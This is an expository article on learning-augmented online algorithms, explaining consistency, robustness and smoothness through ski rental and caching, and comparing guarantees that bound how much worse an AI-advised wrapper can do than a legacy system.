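# Bounding how much worse an AI advisor can do than the legacy system it replaces

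## What the guarantee says: consistency, robustness and trust

Algorithms with predictions, often called learning-augmented algorithms, take advice from a machine-learning system and have a proven limit on how much bad advice can worsen their performance. The field is part of theoretical computer science and took its present form in 2018. Its results are relevant to a common engineering problem, in which an organisation has a working procedure, is considering an AI system that usually does better, and needs to know how bad the outcome can be when it doesn't.

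A cache is a small, fast memory in front of a large, slow one. When it is full and a new item arrives, it must evict another item, commonly the one that has gone unused for longest (least recently used, or LRU). Suppose a team wants to override LRU with a model that predicts when each item will next be requested. LRU is then the legacy system, the procedure in use before the AI, and the model is the advisor. The code that combines the two is the wrapper. Any guarantee applies to the wrapper, since nobody can guarantee the advisor's accuracy.

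Operators have been slow to make this swap. *Learning-Augmented Heuristics* (Xia, Nixon and colleagues, 2026) reports that production caches overwhelmingly run on fixed rules such as LRU and that very few adaptive or learned policies, if any, have gone into use. Their replays of 1,035 request logs from production systems suggest one reason. 3L-Cache, the best earlier policy on average, had a miss ratio 8.8% above that of FIFO, a rule that evicts whatever came in first, on its worst log. Their own design, where a model only picks the settings of a fixed rule, kept the worst increase to 0.8%. That is a good result, but it doesn't limit the increase on other logs, as a worst-case guarantee must.

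### Online problems and the competitive ratio

In an online problem decisions fall due before the input is complete: the cache has to evict something now, whatever the next thousand requests turn out to be. Write x for the whole input, ALG(x) for the cost that an algorithm runs up on it, and OPT(x) for the offline optimum, the lowest cost achievable by someone who knew all of x from the start. In caching the cost is the number of misses, and the offline optimum has a simple recipe, Bélády's rule: evict the item whose next request lies furthest in the future. The standard yardstick for an online algorithm is its competitive ratio,

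competitive ratio = sup over all x of ALG(x) / OPT(x),

where "sup" (supremum) means the largest value, or the limit that the values approach. For an algorithm that makes random choices, ALG(x) is the expected cost. Some theorems have the form ALG(x) ≤ r · OPT(x) + a, with a fixed additive term a that is negligible only when the total cost is large. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey of the field, make a point of reporting such constants, and anyone who judges a guarantee should look for them.

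The ratio covers every possible input, so it is a coarse measure. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii point out in *Competitive caching with machine learned advice* (2018) that, for a cache with room for k items, every deterministic rule has a ratio at least proportional to k, and almost any reasonable rule achieves a ratio of that order. The ratio therefore doesn't distinguish LRU from rules that do badly in practice. An algorithm with advice can beat such bounds when the future is predictable.

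### Consistency, robustness and smoothness

Let y be the advice, here a forecast of x, and ALG(x, y) the cost of the wrapper when the truth is x and the forecast is y. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, give the two central definitions compactly:

consistency: c = sup over x of ALG(x, x) / OPT(x)

robustness: r = sup over x and y of ALG(x, y) / OPT(x)

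Consistency is the competitive ratio when the advice is perfect, and robustness is the competitive ratio when the advice may be arbitrarily wrong. Both are worst cases over every input, but consistency assumes that the forecast matches the input.

Real forecasts are mostly a little wrong, and smoothness covers that middle ground. Write η for the error of the advice, measured in whatever way suits the problem. A smoothness guarantee is a bound

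ALG(x, y) / OPT(x) ≤ f(η),

where f never decreases as η grows. At η = 0 it gives a consistency bound. If f grows for ever, it gives no robustness at all, a point on which Zhao and colleagues insist because a formula with an error term in it is easily mistaken for a cap.

*Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) gives a small example of what can happen without a cap. A cache holds two items. The requests are c, then a and b in alternation for a long time, then c again. The advisor is right about a and b but always predicts that c will be requested next. A cache that applies Bélády's rule to these forecasts never evicts c, so a and b keep pushing each other out of the one remaining slot. With 500 rounds of a and b and an initially empty cache, this causes 1,001 misses, compared with 4 for the optimum. Doubling the rounds roughly doubles the ratio. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii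 prove that the obvious fix, discarding any item whose predicted time has passed, fails in the same way on other sequences.

### Ski rental and its classical rule

Caching is too intricate for a first full calculation. The field's usual test case is ski rental. A skier can rent skis at 1 a day or buy them once for B, and does not know how many days x the season will last. The same choice arises whenever a cheap short-term option competes with an expensive lasting one, for instance when a small company rents cloud machines by the day and wonders whether to buy its own. Someone who knew x would rent throughout a short season and buy on the first day of a long one, so

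OPT = min{x, B}.

The classical rule, or break-even rule, is to rent for B − 1 days and buy on day B. If the season ends before day B, the skier has paid x, which is optimal. Otherwise the skier pays (B − 1) + B = 2B − 1, while OPT is B. The rule therefore never costs more than twice OPT. With B = 100, the skier pays at most 199 when the optimum is 100.

No deterministic rule improves on this. Without advice, such a rule can only fix a purchase day t. If the season ends that day, the skier has paid t − 1 + B and used the skis once. For t up to B, the lowest possible cost is t, and the ratio (t − 1 + B)/t is smallest at t = B, where it equals 2 − 1/B. For later t, the lowest possible cost stays at B while the skier's cost keeps growing, so the ratio is worse. The break-even rule corresponds to the legacy system because it is simple, needs no forecast and has a worst case that is easy to state.

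### Adding a forecast

An advisor supplies a forecast y of the number of skiing days, with error η = |x − y|. The naive strategy is to buy on the first day if y ≥ B and otherwise to rent throughout. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, the corrected version of a 2018 paper, show that this strategy costs at most OPT + η, so it is optimal when the forecast is perfect. But if B is 100, the forecast is 20 days and the season lasts 1,000 days, the skier pays 1,000 in rent when buying at the start would have cost 100. That ratio of 10 rises to 100 for a season of 10,000 days, and it grows without limit as the season lengthens. A false forecast of a long season is less dangerous because the skier loses at most the price of the skis, though in a one-day season that still means paying 100 instead of 1.

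Their remedy moves both purchase days towards the classical one. It has a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1:

- if y ≥ B, buy at the start of day λB;
- if y < B, buy at the start of day B/λ,

with fractions rounded up to the next whole day. A forecast of a long season thus makes the skier buy early, though not at once, and a forecast of a short season makes the skier buy late, though not never. At λ = 1 both days coincide with day B and the forecast has no effect. As λ approaches 0 the rule turns into the naive one. Vitercik (2024), in *Algorithms with predictions*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, describes these ends of the range as zero trust and complete trust. A smaller λ means more trust.

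Kumar and colleagues prove that the competitive ratio of this rule is at most

min{ 1 + 1/λ, 1 + λ + η / ((1 − λ) · OPT) }.

Setting η = 0 gives a consistency of 1 + λ. The first term does not depend on η, so it holds for any forecast and gives a robustness of 1 + 1/λ.

Both bounds come from comparing what the skier spends with the optimum. If the forecast is long, the skier rents for just under λB days and then buys, spending at most (1 + λ)B in total. If the season really is long, the optimum is B and the ratio is at most 1 + λ. The worst case is a season that ends on the purchase day, when the optimum is only λB and the ratio is (1 + λ)/λ, or 1 + 1/λ. If the forecast is short and correct, the skier only rents and pays exactly OPT. If the forecast is short but the season runs past day B/λ, the skier pays at most B/λ + B against an optimum of B, so the ratio is again at most 1 + 1/λ. The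 two purchase days are chosen so that this cap is the same whichever way the forecast is wrong.

With B = 100 and λ = 1/2 the skier buys on day 50 or on day 200, and the guarantee is a consistency of 1.5 and a robustness of 3. The actual bills come out just below:

| Forecast | Season | Skier pays | OPT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| long, right | 100 days or more | 49 + 100 = 149 | 100 | 1.49 |
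| long, wrong | ends on day 50 | 49 + 100 = 149 | 50 | 2.98 |
| short, right | x days, under 100 | x | x | 1 |
| short, wrong | 200 days or more | 199 + 100 = 299 | 100 | 2.99 |

The cap of 3 is worse than the 2 that the break-even rule offers with no advisor at all. Newcomers often expect "robust" to mean "no worse than before", and in this literature it doesn't. It means only that some finite cap exists whatever the advice. The skier who wants 1.5 on the good days accepts 3 instead of 2 on the bad ones, and the terms get steeper as trust grows:

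| λ | Purchase day if forecast is long | Purchase day if forecast is short | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 50 | 200 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 25 | 400 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

Going from 1/2 to 1/4 lowers the consistency by 0.25 and raises the cap by 2. The next step lowers the consistency by 0.15 and raises the cap by 6. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) proved that no deterministic rule can achieve a better trade-off when B is large.

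A rule that draws the purchase day at random can have better bounds, but they apply to the average over the random draw. Kumar and colleagues give one that, at a cap of about 3, has a consistency of about 1.22 instead of 1.5. With B = 100 and a forecast of a long season, it buys on the first day about 2% of the time. If the season ends that day, the skier has paid 100 when renting would have cost 1. Someone who faces the choice thousands of times can accept that risk, but for a single large purchase the deterministic cap is the relevant one.

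### Small errors

Suppose λ is 1/2, the forecast is 110 days and the season lasts 90. The skier buys on day 50 and pays 149, which is 1.66 times the optimum of 90. The forecast is off by 20 days, so the bound on this ratio is 1.5 + 20/(0.5 · 90), or 1.94.

Oddly, the factor 1/(1 − λ) in that error term grows as trust in the forecast falls. At λ = 0.9, where the rule hardly uses the forecast, the bound multiplies the forecast error by ten. This growth is an artifact of the proof. Benomar and Perchet redid the analysis and replaced the factor with 1 + λ, which is 1.9 at λ = 0.9. Their bound for the example above is 1.83.

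They also showed that the late purchase day protects against small forecast errors. On a short forecast, the skier could buy on any day between B and B/λ without changing the consistency or robustness bound, because the long-forecast branch already accounts for both. But suppose the forecast is 99 days and the season lasts 100. A skier who buys on day 100 pays 199, while one who waits for day 200 pays 100, the minimum possible. The early date does better on average. If the forecast falls on the correct side of B nine times in ten, their bound on the expected ratio at λ = 1/2 is 1.55 with the early date and 1.65 with the late one.

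In other problems the jump is worse. Benomar and Perchet, using a term from earlier work, call an algorithm brittle if even the smallest error can worsen its performance from its consistency bound to its robustness bound. No real forecast is exact, so a brittle wrapper's consistency figure is almost worthless, and a buyer who sees only c and r on a data sheet can't tell whether the wrapper is brittle.

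### Trust comes before the evidence

The skier has to choose λ before the season, but the error η = |x − y| is known only when the season ends. The "min" in the guarantee can therefore mislead. The smaller of its two terms does bound the ratio, but the skier can't tell which term that is when deciding, and so can't pick a small λ for good forecasts and a large one for bad forecasts. Zhao and colleagues add that a wrapper that adjusts its trust along the way needs a signal it can observe in time and a separate theorem.

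The choice of λ reflects the practitioner's attitude to risk. As Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii explain, a practitioner with high confidence in the predictions takes a small λ, while a risk-averse one takes a larger λ. At λ = 1/2, even when the forecast of a long season is right, the skier spends 49 on rent that someone who fully trusted the forecast would have saved.

Typical results can be far below the cap. Kumar and colleagues simulated the rule with B = 100, λ = 1/2 and seasons of random length up to 400 days, adding bell-shaped noise to the true length to make the forecast. Averaged over 10,000 trials, the rule beat the best classical method without forecasts, a randomised one, until the noise had a standard deviation of about 200 days. This suggests that even mediocre forecasts can be useful. But the test is an easy one because the noise centres on the true length, which will not be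 the case for the errors of an advisor that is out of date or that somebody is manipulating.

### No assumption about the advisor

Lykouris and Vassilvitskii set up the framework in 2018, for caching. They started from the ways trained models fail in use. A model trained to minimize average error may still make large errors on a few outliers. Its accuracy in training carries over only while live data resemble the training data, and drift or an adversary can end that resemblance. They therefore treated the advisor as a black box and stated their results in terms of its error on the actual input, without modeling where the error comes from. In the same year, Kumar and colleagues applied the approach to ski rental and job scheduling and made the tradeoff between consistency and robustness explicit.

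The vocabulary has changed since the 2018 caching paper, which uses "robust" to describe how the ratio depends on error, now called smoothness, and "competitive" for what is now called robustness. The direction of λ also varies, even within one paper. A smaller λ means more trust in Kumar and colleagues' ski rental rule, but less trust in their scheduling algorithm. Wei and Zhang use a smaller λ for more trust in both problems.

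These guarantees are interesting for AI systems whose workings nobody can inspect because they treat the advisor as a black box. The cap of 3 in the ski example holds whether the forecast comes from a neural network, a spreadsheet or someone trying to mislead the skier. It requires no test set, accuracy estimate or promise from the vendor. The costs must be as stated, and the skier must stick to the two purchase days. Because the guarantee doesn't depend on the advisor's accuracy, it doesn't show how often the advice will be good. An advisor that is right 99 times in 100 has the same c and r as one that is always wrong. The advice must also be in the form the theorem uses, which here is a number of days. Zhao and colleagues note that a free-form answer from a language model has no consistency or robustness guarantee until someone has turned it into such a quantity, defined what counts as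 error, and proved a bound for the result.

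## Decide what the AI is compared with: the best possible result or the legacy system

The cap of 3 in the ski example is a multiple of OPT. But an organisation with a working legacy system knows roughly what that system costs, and wants to know how much more it could pay after the switch. If LEG(x) is the cost of the legacy system on input x, the organisation needs a bound on ALG(x, y) / LEG(x), whereas standard robustness bounds ALG(x, y) / OPT(x).

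A cap against OPT does imply a cap against the legacy system. No procedure can cost less than OPT, so

ALG(x, y) ≤ r · OPT(x) ≤ r · LEG(x).

This guarantee is often too loose to be useful. Suppose a legacy scheduler runs at 1.2 times OPT. A wrapper with r = 3 may run at 3 times OPT, which is 3/1.2 = 2.5 times the scheduler's result, and still keep its guarantee. The closer the legacy system is to OPT, the further the wrapper can fall behind it.

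In the ski example with B = 100 and λ = 1/2, the choice of benchmark changes how bad each false forecast looks. The skier paid 149 in the short season and 299 in the long one. These are 2.98 and 2.99 times OPT, so the two errors look about equally bad. Under the break-even rule, the skier would have paid 50 and 199. Compared with that rule, the skier paid nearly three times as much in the short season and about 50% more in the long one.

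Published competitive ratios can also make a wrapper look safer than the legacy system when it could perform much worse. For a cache that holds 100 items, LRU has a competitive ratio of 100, while a randomised wrapper might have r = 10. But on a workload where LRU has 1.2 times as many misses as OPT, that wrapper may have over eight times as many misses as LRU.

The term "robust" can be confusing because some papers use it for a comparison with older methods. *Learning-Augmented Online Minimization with Dual Predictions* (2026) defines it as performing no worse than classical online algorithms. For one covering problem, the paper proves that a combination of m algorithms has at most m times the cost of the best one on any input. If the combination consists of an advisor and a legacy system, "no worse" therefore allows up to twice the legacy system's cost.

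### The degradation factor

Zeynali, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Data-driven Competitive Algorithms for Online Knapsack and Set Cover*, put the existing procedure into the formula. They don't forecast the input. They take a family of algorithms A(θ) with an adjustable parameter θ, keep only the settings with an acceptable worst case, and let past data pick among those. Their test of what is acceptable is the degradation factor DF, which satisfies

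CR(A(θ)) ≤ DF(A(θ)) · CR(A(θ₀)).

CR is the competitive ratio, and A(θ₀) is the baseline algorithm, which can be either the one with the best possible ratio or the one in current use.

A modest factor can leave a lot of room for tuning. In ski rental, the parameter is the purchase day b, and the factor relative to the break-even rule is 1/2 + max{B/(2b), b/(2B)}. A limit of 2 therefore allows any purchase day from B/3 to 3B. In online set cover, items arrive one by one and the algorithm must cover them with few sets. The baseline's parameter is 2, and with 100,000 sets to choose from, any value from 1.67 to 3.93 worsens the competitive ratio by at most 10%.

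Zeynali and colleagues tested the method on an electric car charging station that must accept or refuse each request on arrival. The rule requires a higher value per unit of energy as the station fills up, and the parameter sets how steeply that requirement rises. They took two months of requests from a Caltech car park with more than 130 chargers and made 100 versions of each day, giving 6,000 instances. For each instance, the rule used the setting that would have been best on the previous one. Profit was 13.7% higher than under the rule with the best competitive ratio. The tuned rule did better on 76% of instances, by 17.8% on average, and worse on 3%, by 6.4% on average. The two rules did equally well on the other 21%.

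A deployer should ask any vendor for that breakdown by instance. But it is weaker evidence about replacing a legacy system than it looks. The baseline was an algorithm designed for extreme inputs, which is easy to beat on ordinary days, and the test didn't include the car park's own procedure. The data had no prices, so the researchers assumed that a request's value rises with the arrival rate. The 6.4% is also an average over the bad instances in the test, so it doesn't bound the result on the next one.

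An AI advisor with a degradation factor of 2 can cost more than twice as much as the legacy system. Suppose the skis cost 300, so that B/3 is a whole number. The break-even rule buys on day 300, and the rule at the early end of the permitted range buys on day 100.

| Season | OPT | Break-even rule | Buying on day 100 | Early buyer's bill relative to break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ends on day 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 + 300 = 399 | 3.99 |
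| 300 days or more | 300 | 299 + 300 = 599 | 99 + 300 = 399 | 0.67 |

The early buyer's worst ratio to OPT is about 4 and the legacy break-even rule's is about 2, so dividing them gives a degradation factor of 2. But these worst cases occur in different seasons. If the season ends on day 100, the early buyer pays four times what the legacy rule would have paid. A skier at the late end of the range, who buys on day 900, pays at most 1,199 when the legacy rule pays 599, or about twice as much. Two rules with the same degradation factor can therefore differ by a factor of two in the most the deployer could pay relative to the legacy rule.

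In general, a degradation factor of φ gives only

ALG(x) ≤ φ · CR(legacy) · OPT(x) ≤ φ · CR(legacy) · LEG(x),

and the legacy system's competitive ratio comes back in as a multiplier. For LRU with 100 items, a "10% degradation" would permit 110 times the cost of LRU on the same requests.

### A cap against the legacy system on the same input

The bound that answers the deployer's question directly is

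ALG(x, y) ≤ (1 + δ) · LEG(x) for every input x and all advice y,

where δ is the loss allowance. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning for Smoothed Online Convex Optimization with Feedback Delay*, prove a bound of this kind for controllers that pay both for the outcome of each round and for changing their setting. Their application is battery management at charging stations, and the legacy system is any given "expert" algorithm. They write λ where δ stands here, and a larger λ gives the AI more freedom, the reverse of the ski rental rule.

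If the legacy system's cost is 1.2 times OPT and δ is 0.1, the wrapper's cost is at most 1.32 times OPT, while the robust wrapper with r = 3 could reach 3 times OPT. A cap against the legacy system also gives a cap against OPT. As Li and colleagues point out, if the legacy system has a competitive ratio of C, the wrapper has a ratio of at most (1 + δ) · C. For the break-even rule, which has a ratio of 2, an allowance of 10% would give 2.2. In the other direction, a cap of r times OPT may guarantee only that the wrapper's cost is at most r times the legacy system's. A deployer who can have only one cap should therefore usually ask for the one against the legacy system.

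A cap relative to the legacy system gives weak protection when that system sometimes fails badly. If the legacy system's result is ten times as bad as OPT, the wrapper's can be eleven times as bad and still meet its guarantee. Many hand-tuned rules have no finite competitive ratio, and a cap relative to such a rule doesn't give the wrapper a finite ratio either. Someone who distrusts the legacy system in unusual conditions also needs a cap relative to OPT. A small δ can also leave the AI little room to improve anything.

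Once the wrapper is in charge, LEG(x) can no longer be observed directly and has to be calculated. Li and colleagues do this by keeping the expert running in the background, on its own history of actions. This works because the controller's actions don't affect the inputs in their problem. The wrapper learns each round's input, perhaps with a delay, and can then calculate what the expert's action would have cost. Until the input arrives, it relies on a known limit on how sharply costs can change. A ski season is also unaffected by the skier's choices. In a server hall, however, the temperature an hour from now depends on the cooling settings now, so the deployer can't calculate the legacy controller's cost in the same way.

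### Limits that hold at every moment

A cap on the total loss doesn't limit when the losses occur. A wrapper allowed 10% excess loss a year could incur all of it in January, and an operator might switch the wrapper off before its performance could recover.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, define a stricter condition for systems whose state responds to their actions. Let J(h) be the wrapper's accumulated cost after h rounds and J_LEG(h) what the legacy system would have accumulated by then under the same conditions. The wrapper is anytime competitive if

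J(h) ≤ (1 + δ) · J_LEG(h) + h · b

in every round h, for every possible sequence of conditions. The slack b is an absolute amount per round. Without it, a stretch in which the legacy system costs nothing would forbid the wrapper any cost at all. Unlike a fixed additive term, h · b grows with time, so a long run doesn't make it negligible.

Suppose the legacy system costs 10 a round, δ is 0.1 and b is 0.5. The wrapper's total cost may then be at most 230 after 20 rounds, against 200 for the legacy system, and at most 1,150 after 100 rounds, against 1,000. The effective allowance is therefore 15%, of which δ accounts for 10%. Because the limit applies to the running total, unused allowance accumulates. If the wrapper matches the legacy system for 99 rounds, its total cost is 990, and its cost in the hundredth round may be as high as 160, sixteen times the legacy cost of that round. If a single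 bad hour can damage equipment, the deployer also needs a limit on each round.

In this framework, the constraint protects something other than the AI's goal. In data-centre cooling, one of the paper's examples, the AI tries to save energy, while the constraint is to keep the temperature in a suitable range, which old rule-based controllers do reliably. In carbon-aware computing, the AI pursues carbon efficiency and revenue, and the constraint covers quality of service. This suits operators who have one requirement they must protect. But a wrapper could meet the temperature constraint perfectly and still use more energy than the legacy controller, because the constraint doesn't cover energy.

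The earlier paper *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) says that a learning system can't be guaranteed never to do worse than its baseline, because its earlier actions may have led to a state from which even the baseline policy recovers poorly. Yang and colleagues get around this by allowing the AI to do somewhat worse than the baseline and by assuming more about the system. The deployer must know how much a change in state or action can affect costs and the next state, as well as a lower limit on the cost of a round, which can be zero. Two runs of the legacy policy from different starting states must also drift apart by no more than a known amount. Cautious estimates of these quantities keep the guarantee valid but keep the AI closer to the legacy system's actions. If the estimates are too optimistic, the proof no longer applies.

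### Limits on the average

Often nobody can supply such constants, but there are logs of the legacy system at work. Safe policy improvement uses those logs to look for a new policy before anyone deploys it. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and V is its expected total reward. As *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes the problem, the deployer fixes an admissible loss ζ and a confidence level, and the new policy must satisfy

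probability that V(new) ≥ V(legacy) − ζ is at least 1 − q,

where q is the accepted risk of a wrong decision. A common method, called baseline bootstrapping, departs from the legacy policy only where the log has enough examples. The full guarantee takes a lot of data: *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the amount needed for each pair of state and action substantial.

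In *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2018) use "safe" to mean only that a policy's expected return is at least that of the baseline. They start from a simulator with a known limit on its error. The policy that does best in the simulator may be worse than the baseline in reality, so their simplest method lowers the reward of each action in proportion to how wrong the simulator could be about it. With these lower rewards, a policy's expected return in the simulator is never above its true expected return. If the best policy's simulated return is above the baseline's known return, the method selects that policy. Otherwise, it keeps the baseline.

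A new policy can cost less than the legacy system on average and still do much worse on some days. Suppose the legacy system costs 100 a day, and the new policy costs 80 on 99 days out of 100 and 1,500 on the remaining day. The new policy's average is 94.2, so it is safe in the average sense, even though once every few months it costs fifteen times as much as the legacy system.

The certificate can also be wrong. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses one part of the data to propose a policy and another to test whether it beats the baseline, and keeps the baseline wherever the proposal abstains. In over 2,000 runs on synthetic data, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. A company that makes one such decision would therefore face up to a 5% chance of adopting a worse policy, and this percentage doesn't measure how much worse the policy would be.

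Other methods learn while the system is running. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its landing page but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the one it picked. If the default page earns μ₀ a day on average and α is the permitted loss, the condition is

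total expected reward after t days ≥ (1 − α) · μ₀ · t, for every t.

Each day with the default page adds αμ₀ to a budget for experiments. With α = 0.1, nine such days make up for one day with no revenue. Wu and colleagues show that saving up first and then experimenting freely multiplies the worst-case learning loss. Their method tries the most promising alternative only if a pessimistic estimate keeps the total above the limit, and otherwise shows the default page. This method only adds a term to the loss. They also prove that, when rewards are random around fixed averages, checking the limit only at the end of the run wouldn't permit a better learning guarantee, which is a reason to require it throughout.

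The condition above constrains average rewards, so a run of bad luck can still push actual revenue below the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead constrains the reward actually received. When learning proceeds in episodes, a cumulative budget has the same weakness as the running total in the cooling example. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a learner can run the baseline for a while and then use the accumulated slack for an entire episode of unrestricted experimentation. If each episode is a patient or a customer, the limit has to apply to every episode, and meeting that limit while still learning well is much harder.

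### The forms side by side

| Guarantee | What it limits | Basis of comparison | When it holds | What the deployer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness r | cost relative to OPT | every input | at the end | a proof for the problem; nothing about the legacy system |
| Degradation factor φ | worst ratio relative to the legacy system's worst ratio | different inputs | at the end | competitive ratios for both |
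| (1 + δ) against the legacy system | cost relative to the legacy cost | the same input, every input | at the end | the legacy system's actions and their cost, or a limit on it |
| Anytime competitiveness | running cost relative to the legacy running cost, plus b per round | the same conditions, every sequence | in every round | limits on how costs and states react; a legacy policy that recovers from disturbance |
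| Safe policy improvement | expected reward | average, with a chance of error | for the policy as a whole | a large log, or a simulator with a known error |
| Conservative bandits | total reward relative to the default | usually average, with a chance of error | at every step | the default's average reward, or time to learn it |

For a large one-off commitment, or where one bad run could be ruinous, only guarantees that hold on every input are relevant. A guarantee about average performance is enough for a web company that makes millions of small, similar decisions, and such a company typically has the logs.

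### Costs outside the formula

These guarantees cover only the quantity someone chose to count. A bound on total cache misses, for example, still holds if a wrapper lowers the total but shifts the misses onto one customer or an emergency service. The guarantees also usually leave out the cost of running the AI. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an automatic scaling system whose objective omits the cost of updating its predictor. If running the advisor costs 5% of the legacy bill, a guarantee of "at most 10% more" means at most 15% more in total.

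The omission matters most when the legacy system is a group of people, because they may have been looking after things that nobody wrote down. *Optimizing Health Coverage in Ethiopia* (Choo, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2026) describes work with the country's health ministry on where to build or upgrade health posts, at $300,000 to $400,000 each before staff and equipment. Regional planners often have a plan already. The algorithm makes several plans, each keeping none, some or all of the planners' sites and filling the remaining places by repeatedly adding the site that brings the most new people within two hours' walk. It returns the plan that covers the most people. Since these plans include the planners' full selection and one made without it, the result never covers fewer people than either. The guarantee allows no loss because coverage, unlike the length of a ski season, can be calculated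 from population forecasts before building starts.

Choo and colleagues also tested the method on health posts that planners had already built in three regions. The purely automatic selection covered more people than the planners' choice in every district, and in 25 districts the combined method beat both. In one example it covered about 20% more people than the planners' choice. The planners may have chosen badly, or they may have been pursuing something other than coverage. Choo and colleagues write that such plans draw on local knowledge and political considerations and often contain valuable local preferences. We can't tell from coverage scores which explanation is right, and "never worse than the expert plan" is true only of coverage.

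Planners can include some of their priorities explicitly in the problem. The tool lets a region set target shares for its districts that the selection must respect, for instance in proportion to the rate of unassisted home births. The guarantee of doing at least as well as the expert plan covers only a single round of building. For plans over several years, the paper proves a bound relative to the best plan of its type instead of the planners' own choice.

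## Find out which tradeoffs cannot be avoided

Some combinations of consistency and robustness are impossible with any advisor or wrapper. For skis that cost 100, no deterministic rule can have a consistency of 1.5 and a robustness of 2.5. If someone offers a buyer such a rule, the buyer can disprove the claim with a few lines of arithmetic.

Most of these impossibility proofs describe two futures that look identical until the wrapper has to act. The advice is right in one and wrong in the other. A wrapper with good consistency has to use the advice when it is right. Because it has the same information in both futures, it takes the same action when the advice is wrong, and that action is then a serious mistake.

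### Two futures in ski rental

Wei and Zhang's proof works as follows for B = 100 and λ = 1/2. The advisor forecasts a 200-day season, and a deterministic rule with a consistency of 1.5 must choose a purchase day t.

- Suppose the forecast is right. The optimum is to buy at once for 100, so the skier may spend at most 150. Renting throughout would cost 200, so the skier has to buy at some point. Buying on day t costs t − 1 in rent plus 100, which is at most 150 only if t is 51 or less.
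- Suppose instead that the season ends on day t. Up to the purchase, the skier has seen exactly the same thing as before and has therefore bought. The bill is t + 99, while renting for t days would have cost t. The ratio is 1 + 99/t, which gets smaller as t grows, so the best the skier can do is to wait until day 51. The ratio is then 150/51, or about 2.94.

For general B and λ, the purchase day can't be later than λB + 1, and the robustness is at least

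1 + (B − 1)/(λB + 1),

which approaches 1 + 1/λ as B grows. The rule of Kumar and colleagues has a worst ratio of 2.99 in this example, so a better rule could lower it by 0.05 at most.

The proof doesn't depend on how the advisor produces its forecast, so a better model doesn't change the bound. New information can change it if it arrives before the purchase and distinguishes the two possible futures. For example, a skier who learns on day 40 whether the resort is about to close faces a different, easier problem.

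*A Universal Error Measure for Input Predictions Applied to Online Graph Problems* (2022) contains a similar proof for the online travelling salesman problem, where requests appear over time at different places. For example, a courier must start and finish at a depot and travels one unit of distance per unit of time. The forecast is that one parcel will be ready at the depot just after time 0.2 and another will be ready one unit away at time 1. The fastest plan is to leave immediately, collect the distant parcel at time 1 and return at time 2. A courier with a consistency of 1.1 has to finish by 2.2, so they cannot wait for the depot parcel before leaving and must be at least 0.8 units away by time 1. If the distant parcel never appears, the best plan was to stay at the depot and finish at 0.2. The courier gets back at 1.8 at the earliest, which is nine times as long. In general, a deterministic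 algorithm with a consistency of 1 + α has a robustness of at least 1/α − 1 in this problem, for α below 1/2.

### What a random purchase day gains

Random choices weaken the argument because the adversary no longer knows the purchase day. Wei and Zhang write the problem as a set of linear inequalities whose unknowns are the probabilities of buying on each day. One inequality limits the expected bill when the forecast is right, and there is another for every possible length of the season. If no probabilities satisfy them all, no such rule exists. They conclude that a rule with robustness r has a consistency of at least

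r · ln(1 + 1/(r − 1)).

The randomised rule of Kumar and colleagues essentially attains this when B is large, so for expected costs the frontier is known as well.

| Robustness | Best consistency, fixed purchase day | Best consistency, random purchase day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 1.05 |

A random purchase day cuts the excess over 1 by half or slightly more, but the terms still get steeper as trust grows.

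### The same argument against the legacy system

A deployer with a loss allowance faces the same two futures, with the legacy bill in place of OPT. The calculation below isn't from a published paper and needs only the two bills. With B = 100, the break-even rule costs x for a season of x days up to 99, and 199 for any longer season. Let the loss allowance be 10%.

Suppose the wrapper buys on some day t before day 100 and the season ends that day. The legacy rule would only have rented, so the wrapper again pays 1 + 99/t times as much as the legacy rule. This ratio falls as t grows, but it is still exactly 2 on day 99. Buying before the legacy rule does therefore risks at least doubling the cost, which a 10% allowance rules out.

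The wrapper can buy only slightly later. If the season lasts until the wrapper buys on day t, the wrapper pays t + 99 and the legacy system pays 199. The limit is 218.90, so the wrapper can buy no later than day 119, when it pays 218.

The wrapper can thus choose any day from 100 to 119. Waiting until day 119 saves money if the season ends between day 100 and day 118, because the skier then pays between 100 and 118 instead of 199. If the season is longer, waiting adds 19 to the bill. The legacy rule's main weakness is that it spends 99 on rent before buying in a long season, and the wrapper can't correct this even if the advisor is always right.

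A larger allowance helps surprisingly little:

| Loss allowance | Earliest purchase day | Latest purchase day | Lowest possible bill for a season of 500 days (legacy: 199) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 119 | 199 |
| 50% | 100 | 199 | 199 |
| 100% | 99 | 299 | 198 |
| 200% | 50 | 498 | 149 |
| 400% | 25 | 896 | 124 |

If the deployer lets the advisor cost up to twice as much as the legacy system, it saves 1 out of 199 in a long season. To save a quarter, the deployer has to accept nearly three times the legacy cost in a bad season.

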